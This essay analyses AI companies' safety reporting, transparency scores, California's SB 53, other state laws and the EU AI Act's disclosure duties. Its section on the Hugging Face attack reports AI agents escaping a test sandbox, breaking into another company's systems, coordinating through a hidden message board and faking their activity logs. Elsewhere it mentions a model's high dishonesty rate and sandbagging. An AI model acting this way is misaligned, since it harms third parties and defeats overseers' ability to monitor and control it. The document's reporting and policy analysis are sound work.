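Google told Fortune on April 2 that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was coming. When the report appeared two weeks later, the company denied breaking its promises, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, thought that Google either hadn't finished its safety testing or had decided to hold back the results until the full release, but outsiders had no way to tell which.

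In the introduction to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised separate reports on dangerous capability evaluations, with one "coming soon". The introduction to the May 9 update no longer contains the promise. By June, however, Google had published some results and concluded that the model had no dangerous capabilities in biology or cyberattack.

OpenAI's explanation for releasing GPT-4.1 without a report, which AllSides (2025) reproduces from a TechCrunch report, is consistent with the wording of the White House pledge. The company's reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, so it was arguably not more powerful than the state of the art. Two days after launching it, OpenAI released two of those stronger models, o3 and o4-mini, with a system card that placed both below the company's High thresholds. One could reasonably infer that GPT-4.1 was below them too.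 But Kahn and Nolan point out that GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, in which OpenAI had found some risks, and that without a report nobody outside the company could tell how much closer GPT-4.1 was to the thresholds.

xAI released Grok 4 on the evening of July 9 without a model card (another name for a system card), according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2025). xAI didn't answer when Fortune asked whether one existed. Some critics concluded that the company had run no dangerous capability tests. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it had run such tests but gave no results, as Nolan reported on July 17.

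xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries a date six weeks after the release. In it, the company named biology as the area of highest concern, because the model without its safeguards scored well above human experts. It also described filters that it had added to block help with biological and chemical weapons. The silence had covered exactly the kind of result that a suspicious reader would have guessed at.

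Such a reader would therefore have been right about Grok 4 and, if Google's own assessment is sound, wrong about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reader would have had no way to tell about GPT-4.1. There were other lapses. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing it. Meta said it had tested whether its Llama 4 models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but didn't publish the results.

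xAI soon became more prompt. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated September 19, it wrote that it had evaluated the model before release. Its report on another model, Grok Code Fast 1, is odder. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on a test for which its own policy, published a week earlier, had set a limit of 50%. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern in a model meant for coding, but did not directly acknowledge the breach. Dishonesty is a tendency rather than a dangerous capability, but the episode is still revealing. A company that feared careful readers would have hidden the number or defended breaking the limit.

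### Thirteen companies compared

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives a broader picture than these cases, which journalists noticed because something was missing. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each had disclosed about its main model. Of the indicators, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources that went into the model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how the model is used and how the company monitors that use.

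The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports, and seven did. They used public documents to compile reports on another six. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest the scores.

The average was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while the best-known developers did much worse: Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers had made several indicators stricter, kept only nine unchanged, and added companies they had never scored before. Still, part of the fall came from companies that stopped disclosing things they had disclosed a year earlier.

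The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The 2026 AI Index, a different Stanford publication, repeats the two averages, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

Few of the Index's indicators concern dangerous capabilities. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. That count overstates how many companies report on dangerous capabilities, because the Index defines risk broadly. IBM's answer on risk evaluation, for example, consists of scores for matters such as explicit content, discrimination and leaks of personal information.

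The researchers attributed the gap to marketing on one side and fear of lawsuits on the other. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Companies mostly gave other reasons for withholding information. Anthropic's standard answer, for 27 indicators, was that the information was proprietary. Google cited trade secrets and reverse engineering, but mainly for questions about computing power and model design, which have little to do with whether a model could help build a weapon.

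Who a company sells to may also affect how much it discloses. The three top scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about them, and the researchers suggest that this gives its supplier more reason to answer. But Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses, and it scored only 39. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the Index's findings mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency, rather than to pressures on the whole industry. Scores ranged from 14 to 95, which makes it hard to argue that such pressures either forced companies to disclose or stopped them.

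### Results without an argument

Published results are of limited use if readers can't tell what they mean. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, argued that the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to support their conclusions. The companies reported scores, often high ones, and declared the model safe enough without explaining why the scores justified that conclusion.

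OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported that the company's Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and found both models below the High threshold in every domain. For biology, where High means real help for people with basic training, the published evidence was four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that the test was ceasing to be informative, and on the other three it matched or beat human experts. A reader who saw only these results could easily have concluded that o3 had reached the High threshold. OpenAI said its models were close to the threshold, but it didn't explain why these scores put o3 below it or what scores would have put it above.

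One commenter replied that a high bar is defensible because a model can beat experts on a test and still be of little practical help. Tests are short and self-contained, while a real project requires long memory and learning along the way. That may well be true, but then the conclusion depends on a judgement about everything the tests leave out. The company should publish that judgement so that biologists can examine it.

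Stein-Perlman also complained of weak elicitation, which outsiders can rarely detect. In its test of AI research ability, Google DeepMind at first gave a model one attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. When it later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72.

The missing thresholds can be traced to the companies' safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere's policy to 34% for Anthropic's, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, so an outsider would struggle to show that a company had violated its policy.

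Low scores are not surprising in such a young field, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. But a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, three times the median. The scores also measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than its policy requires.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that several judged risk partly by what competitors were doing. When OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025, for instance, it said it might release a model posing a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Kahn and Nolan. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave none of them more than a C+ and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind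 and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

### Half of the comparison

Companies can also choose which version of a model to report on. Bowen and colleagues want them to report results both with and without safeguards, and explain what each combination of results would mean for a release.

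| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to release, even as a downloadable file |
| No dangerous capability found | Often complies | May be safe to release, but the safeguards must improve before a more capable model arrives |
| Dangerous capability found | Refuses reliably | May be safe as a restricted service, but not as a downloadable file |
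| Dangerous capability found | Often complies | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

Readers can't tell the first row from the third if a company reports only on the protected version, or the third from the fourth if it reports only on the unprotected version.

Bowen and colleagues surveyed published reports in early 2025 and found that companies rarely gave test results for a model both with and without its safeguards. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models, without specifying how low the refusal rate was, and published no matching results for the protected versions. Google reported only on the protected version of Gemini 1.5, although customers could quite easily remove its safeguards by retraining it on data of their choice. Meta publicly described its tests of Llama 3.1 on chemical, biological and nuclear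 weapons in a single sentence, without making clear which version it had tested. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model included no safety evaluation.

xAI published its report on Grok 4 late, but the report covered more than most of these. It gave biology scores without safeguards and found that the model with safeguards answered at most 1% of plainly harmful chat requests and 14% of harmful tasks that involved using tools. Those figures put Grok 4 roughly in the third row. But the two sets of tests were different, so they don't show how much of the model's biological ability a determined user could still access.

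### Why silence was affordable

Some reports may have been late because they take time to prepare, and a company in a hurry can launch sooner by writing the report afterwards. This explains less convincingly why companies publish different amounts about capabilities and risks. Risk tests can be expensive, but Meta and xAI had already run theirs when they released their models without the results.

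Fear of liability explains that gap more easily. But it should also lead companies to hide their worst findings most carefully, and in 2025 several companies published theirs. OpenAI wrote that its models were nearly able to help novices make biological weapons, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might already have dangerous capabilities, and xAI reported Grok 4's biology scores in the same document that announced new filters. Bad news probably harms a company less when it comes with a remedy, which would also give the company a reason to wait until the remedy is ready.

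Having to address both customers and regulators would produce much the same gap as liability, because companies would show customers what a model can do and keep from regulators what it might do wrong. Skill at cyberattack could help to tell these explanations apart, because customers and regulators react to it differently, but the Index doesn't score it separately.

Doubt about whether the companies had run any tests could explain why they published no results in the first weeks of the Gemini and Grok cases. But Google soon said it had tested its model, and xAI's adviser said the same of Grok 4. Anyone who believed them should have read the missing results as bad news, and the pressure to publish should have risen. Google still took another two weeks to publish, and xAI took about another month. Perhaps people didn't believe them, since a company can't easily prove it ran a test without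 showing the result.

Inattention among customers and officials fits the whole pattern best. It would explain why companies could publish late, leave out thresholds, report on one version of a model and even print a score that broke their own rules. Researchers and journalists did notice, usually within days, but they don't buy many models and can't restrict them. Companies that sell to businesses scored higher, which also supports this explanation, though with so few companies the evidence is only suggestive.

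The evidence can't show whether customers failed to notice the missing reports or noticed and didn't care. This matters because the unraveling argument assumes that a company loses something when people think its model is dangerous. Someone who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets bears almost none of the risk that a stranger will use it to make a weapon, and may keep paying for it even after drawing the right conclusion from the company's silence. In that case, informing customers better would change very little. Sales figures from before and after a missing report might help settle this, but neither the Index nor the news reports looked at them.

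When a company publishes nothing, outsiders usually can't learn what it withheld. Grok 4 is an exception because xAI eventually published, but one case isn't enough to establish how often companies hold back bad results rather than unfinished ones. Later reports are less clear evidence of what companies disclose voluntarily. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, includes an assessment of dangerous capabilities, but California's disclosure law had taken effect by then, so publication was no longer simply the company's choice.

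## California's disclosure law and its first year

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, was the first law in the country to make AI developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. It was a compromise that followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. That bill would have required the leading companies to undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut down their models, whereas SB 53 relies mainly on publication and reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, reports that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have passed.

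### Whom the law covers, and for which risks

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Nearly all of these duties concern catastrophic risk, which is defined narrowly in the text of the law, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the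 control of its developer or user. Risk from information the model provides doesn't count if that information is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

The wording on cyberattacks leaves a large gap. If a criminal gang used a model to shut down a power grid, the attack would probably fall outside the definition as long as the gang was directing it. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks has no exception for attacks directed by humans.

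| Duty | Who has it | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | At all times, with a review every year | The public |
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | At or before release | The public |
| Summarize risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | At or before release | The public |
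| Summarize assessments of the risk from using models inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Report an incident that puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |

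The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using those models internally. A company can change its framework at any time, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

A system card can serve as the release report. Release means making a model available for use by anyone outside the company, even if only a few trusted customers. Lending the model to an evaluator or using it internally doesn't count. OpenAI chose to announce in August that Astra might have Critical ability in cyberattack. SB 53 did not require the announcement because the company had not yet released the model.

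### What a developer must test and reveal

SB 53 requires a large developer to write its own framework, carry out the assessments the framework calls for, and summarize the results when it releases a model. The law does not require developers to test for any particular capability, and it contains no general duty to reveal dangerous capabilities they find.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. The company must run the tests, because breaking its own framework is a violation, and it must summarize the results even if they are bad. But if the framework doesn't mention radiological weapons, the company has no duty to test for them. If an employee discovers that the model is good at designing them, the company can leave that out of the release report, because the discovery didn't come from an assessment under the framework.

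Two other provisions limit what the company can hide. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, so calling the model safe after such a discovery would be legally risky. Its summaries for the emergency office must also cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not the framework required that assessment. However, these summaries are confidential, and the company has nothing to summarize if nobody writes an assessment.

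Legislators knew the bill left much to the companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written less than three weeks before Newsom signed the bill, noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Developers would only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks. A developer would probably break the law by leaving thresholds out of its framework, but probably not by making them vague.

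The law also requires little of the tests themselves. It sets no minimum for elicitation, doesn't require results from a model without its safeguards, and doesn't require a company to state in advance what score would put a model over a threshold. A company could repeat most of the reporting practices that critics complained about in 2025 without breaking the law. The duty to disclose can also discourage testing, because a company must publish the results of whatever assessments its framework calls for and so has a reason to call for fewer.

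### Redactions, whistleblowers and fines

Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they cut and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't require them to send that version to any official, so a regulator who doubts a redaction would have to ask for it.

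The ban on misleading statements exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception matters most for claims that a model lacks a capability. A company that tests a model lightly, finds no dangerous capability and says so may be wrong without breaking the ban, unless the state can show that the company's confidence was unreasonable.

Whistleblowers could reveal what a company leaves out, but the law's new protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments that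 removed protection from contractors and others. Other employees can still use their existing right under California law to report illegal conduct, including breaches of SB 53, but a product engineer might have no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

Only the Attorney General can seek fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for a large developer, one maximum fine would equal 0.2% of revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the section on fines applies only to large developers.

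### New York and Illinois

New York passed the RAISE Act in late 2025 and settled its final text in March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315 in mid-2026. All three states' laws require developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state, according to the consulting firm KPMG (2026). KPMG thinks the laws could become a national standard in practice if Congress doesn't act.

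| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | September 2025 | Late 2025 | Mid-2026 |
| Published safety protocols | Required | Required | Required |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Not compared here |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The state plans to assign implementation to an office in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers (KPMG, 2026).

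The Illinois audits are the biggest difference between the three. California's bill had also included independent audits, starting in 2030, until legislators removed them to meet opponents' concerns. Engine, a group that represents startups, reports in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar ones. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, which a reader of its system card usually can't. The audit's standard determines whether the auditor can also judge if the company promised enough.

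### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework called for special safeguards for models rated High, to stop them from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place.

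OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High ability in cyberattack with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

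If OpenAI's reading of the framework is right, the case depends on its claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, given that an earlier, less advanced model had already led the benchmarks for completing tasks without help. SB 53 doesn't specify how much evidence a company needs to conclude that a model lacks a capability. Its good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statements about the model, but it doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework.

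The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Even so, by February 2026, a company accused of breaking a promise about catastrophic risk had to explain why it was not also breaking the law. When xAI published a dishonesty score above its own limit in 2025, critics had no such law to cite and could only point out the broken promise.

### The attack on Hugging Face

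In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and isolated them from the open internet, except for an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in that service, used it to move through OpenAI's research network, and reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems.

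About 1,200 AI agents had found a hidden message board where they could leave each other notes, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system has broken into its infrastructure, but doesn't know which model was behind it |
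| July 20 | OpenAI discloses a separate case, in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the website GitHub |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its own models attacked Hugging Face |
| July 28 | OpenAI discloses that the attack also reached accounts and services at other companies |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a longer account |

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, dates the attack to July 11, ten days before OpenAI's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had by then reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in. OpenAI said it had identified its own models after investigating. Hugging Face had already gone public, so the episode doesn't show whether OpenAI would have disclosed the attack unprompted.

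OpenAI's account of which models were responsible for the attack changed somewhat as it learned more. In July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed most of it to a research model for internal use only. This matters because SB 53 requires a company to publish a report on a model only if it releases the model. The emergency office might have received a summary of the risks from using the research model internally, but outsiders cannot check.

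OpenAI also let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Their report covered June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the problem. The public therefore learned much less about what OpenAI knew before the attack than about what the agents did.

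### Why the attack was not a reportable incident

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Two involve death or bodily injury, one from stolen model weights and the other from a loss of control. The third covers harm on the catastrophic scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Nobody has reported such harm from the Hugging Face attack. Legislators added the harm requirement to several categories in a late change to the bill.

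The fourth kind fits the attack better. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, when this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads that exclusion as covering OpenAI's test, but the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception of the developer. Agents that faked their logs and used secret messages arguably deceived the developer outside any test designed to elicit deception. The state would still have to find that this demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and its emergency office evidently didn't think the law's conditions were met.

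Even if the duty had applied, it might not have brought notice of this attack much sooner, since OpenAI announced it within 15 days. The duty would have mattered more for incidents that stayed private. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed May case in which agents took over a German website. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models after OpenAI did. None of these cases triggered a report under SB 53 either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

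In late August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's proposed test, which would cover conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The test would cover the Hugging Face attack but not a model with the same skills that stayed inside its test environment, so the public might still learn about a dangerous capability only after the model had used it on someone.

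### The lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His two claims are that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a community or a considerable number of people. He did not bring the case under SB 53.

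Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its work and tested models it knew to be dangerous, without adequate safeguards or monitoring. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI counted these cases itself, and not all of them were cyberattacks. Bonta says the full extent of the problem remains unknown because OpenAI hasn't been open about it.

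OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

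The older laws give the state powers that SB 53 lacks. Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 400 violations by one defendant would equal a single maximum fine under SB 53. But he also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. For a company of OpenAI's size, those orders could matter far more than a fine. The case also lets the state demand documents and question witnesses, which could reveal information about the other incidents that SB 53 never required OpenAI to report.

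### The case for trust but verify

The best argument for a law like SB 53 is that legislators don't yet know enough to write a stricter one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that governments may be stuck with bad rules if they fix the details too early, but if they wait, serious harm may occur before they act. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and publish the evidence behind them. Officials can check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better rules.

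Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, made the opposing case when he accused OpenAI of breaking the law. He called the possible violation especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets". By his summary, a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change it as necessary. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to say it "may consider" pausing development, which carries almost no risk of a fine, rather than firmly commit to a pause and risk being fined if it doesn't follow through. Several companies had weakened their commitments before they faced any penalty for breaking them.

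Both arguments are sound, but the first depends on verification, and SB 53 provides little for that. The emergency office receives summaries that the companies write themselves. From January 2027, it must publish a yearly report that anonymizes and combines the incidents it has reviewed. If the office keeps to its reading of the threshold, that report won't include the best-known AI incident of 2026. Ziosi and her colleagues themselves want California to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it hears about serious incidents.

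In September, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent auditors, and AB 1405, which creates a public registry of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. On November 18, he released recommendations that go much further. Under them, the state would set baseline standards itself, companies would have to accept independent testing during training, development and release, and officials could order a dangerous model to be shut down, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

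CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, and that whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The panel behind the recommendations also suggested that the state, rather than the company, might choose a model's auditor. A METR staff member had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

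The proposals for incident reports would help the state learn about attacks that have already happened. Baseline standards and independent testing could do more to reveal capabilities that nobody has used yet, because a company would no longer decide alone what to look for or how hard to look. None of these proposals is law. The Legislature returns on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut models down.

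## Reports to governments rather than the public in Europe and the United States

California's law relies mainly on publication, although developers must also send the state some summaries that the public never sees. The European Union and the US federal government rely much more on confidential disclosure to authorities. The EU requires such disclosure for the most capable models. The US government briefly required it too, but now only invites it.

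A developer may withhold a public report on a model's skill at cyberattack because of how customers, regulators, rivals or criminals would respond. A report that only the regulator reads carries fewer of these risks, so the developer should be willing to disclose more in it. But the regulator also has the most power to delay a release, so a developer with a bad result still has a reason to hide it unless the law compels it to report.

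### The European duties

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those at or near the frontier. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how they can do so. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that the drafting process had nearly 1,000 participants. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

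The Code is voluntary. Signatories have a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, though signing is not conclusive proof, and companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI, which Soares lists as X, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

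Every signatory to the safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Unlike a company covered by SB 53, a signatory must assess all four even if its own policy omits one, as OpenAI's omits persuasion.

### What the model report must contain

Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory must write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report covers much of what critics found missing from companies' public documents in 2025.

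| Missing from many public reports in 2025 | What the AI Office should receive |
|---|---|
| An argument linking the scores to the decision to release | A detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would fail |
| Thresholds set in advance | Measurable levels of risk, defined by what a model can do, in the company's safety framework |
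| The effort that went into elicitation | How the company ran and scored each test, and how it elicited the model's abilities |
| Results with and without safeguards | A comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited |
| Material for checking the scores | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more on request |

The company may redact only what national security law requires it to. It must normally deliver the report by the day of release. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it thinks the company is acting in good faith, but the company must first submit an interim report with its justification. For its most capable models, the company must usually send an update at least every six months.

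The Code also sets a standard for how thoroughly developers must test for dangerous capabilities, which SB 53 does not. Testers must use state-of-the-art elicitation, at least matching what the relevant attackers could achieve, and must guard against sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. They should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A developer that tests lightly and finds nothing would therefore be breaking its commitments. But "state of the art" is open to interpretation, and the AI Office must judge the testing largely from the developer's own report.

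The Code leaves a larger gap for models that a company keeps to itself, because the company does not have to file a model report until it wants to put a model on the market. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, the Code would not have required a report on the internal research model that OpenAI blamed for most of the attack.

The duty to report incidents applies throughout a model's life, including development. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A cyberattack by a model can count even if it kills no one and causes less than a billion dollars in damage, so the Hugging Face attack fits the Code's wording much better than California's.

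### Outside evaluators and the public summary

A signatory must have qualified outside evaluators test a model before release, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that already counts as safe. To qualify, the new model must score at most trivially higher on relevant benchmarks and bring no materially new risk. A smaller, cheaper model may qualify, but a company's new flagship rarely will.

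The other exception is for a company that looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company may then go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Evaluators must not depend financially on the company. If the AI Office reads this condition strictly, it could exclude many of the most experienced groups.

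After release, the company must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days unless the case is exceptional, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

The public is entitled to much less information than the AI Office is. A signatory must publish a summary of its framework and model report only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but need not include the samples, the details of elicitation or the full justification, so an outside biologist may be unable to tell why a developer released a model despite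 its high score on a biology test.

### What the AI Office can enforce

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has since postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category, to December 2027 and August 2028. The enforcement date for general-purpose models did not change. Models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

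The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and impose fines. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, the maximum fine for inadequate safety measures is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could pay up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the office's work and that people who work with AI companies can use a new tool to report violations.

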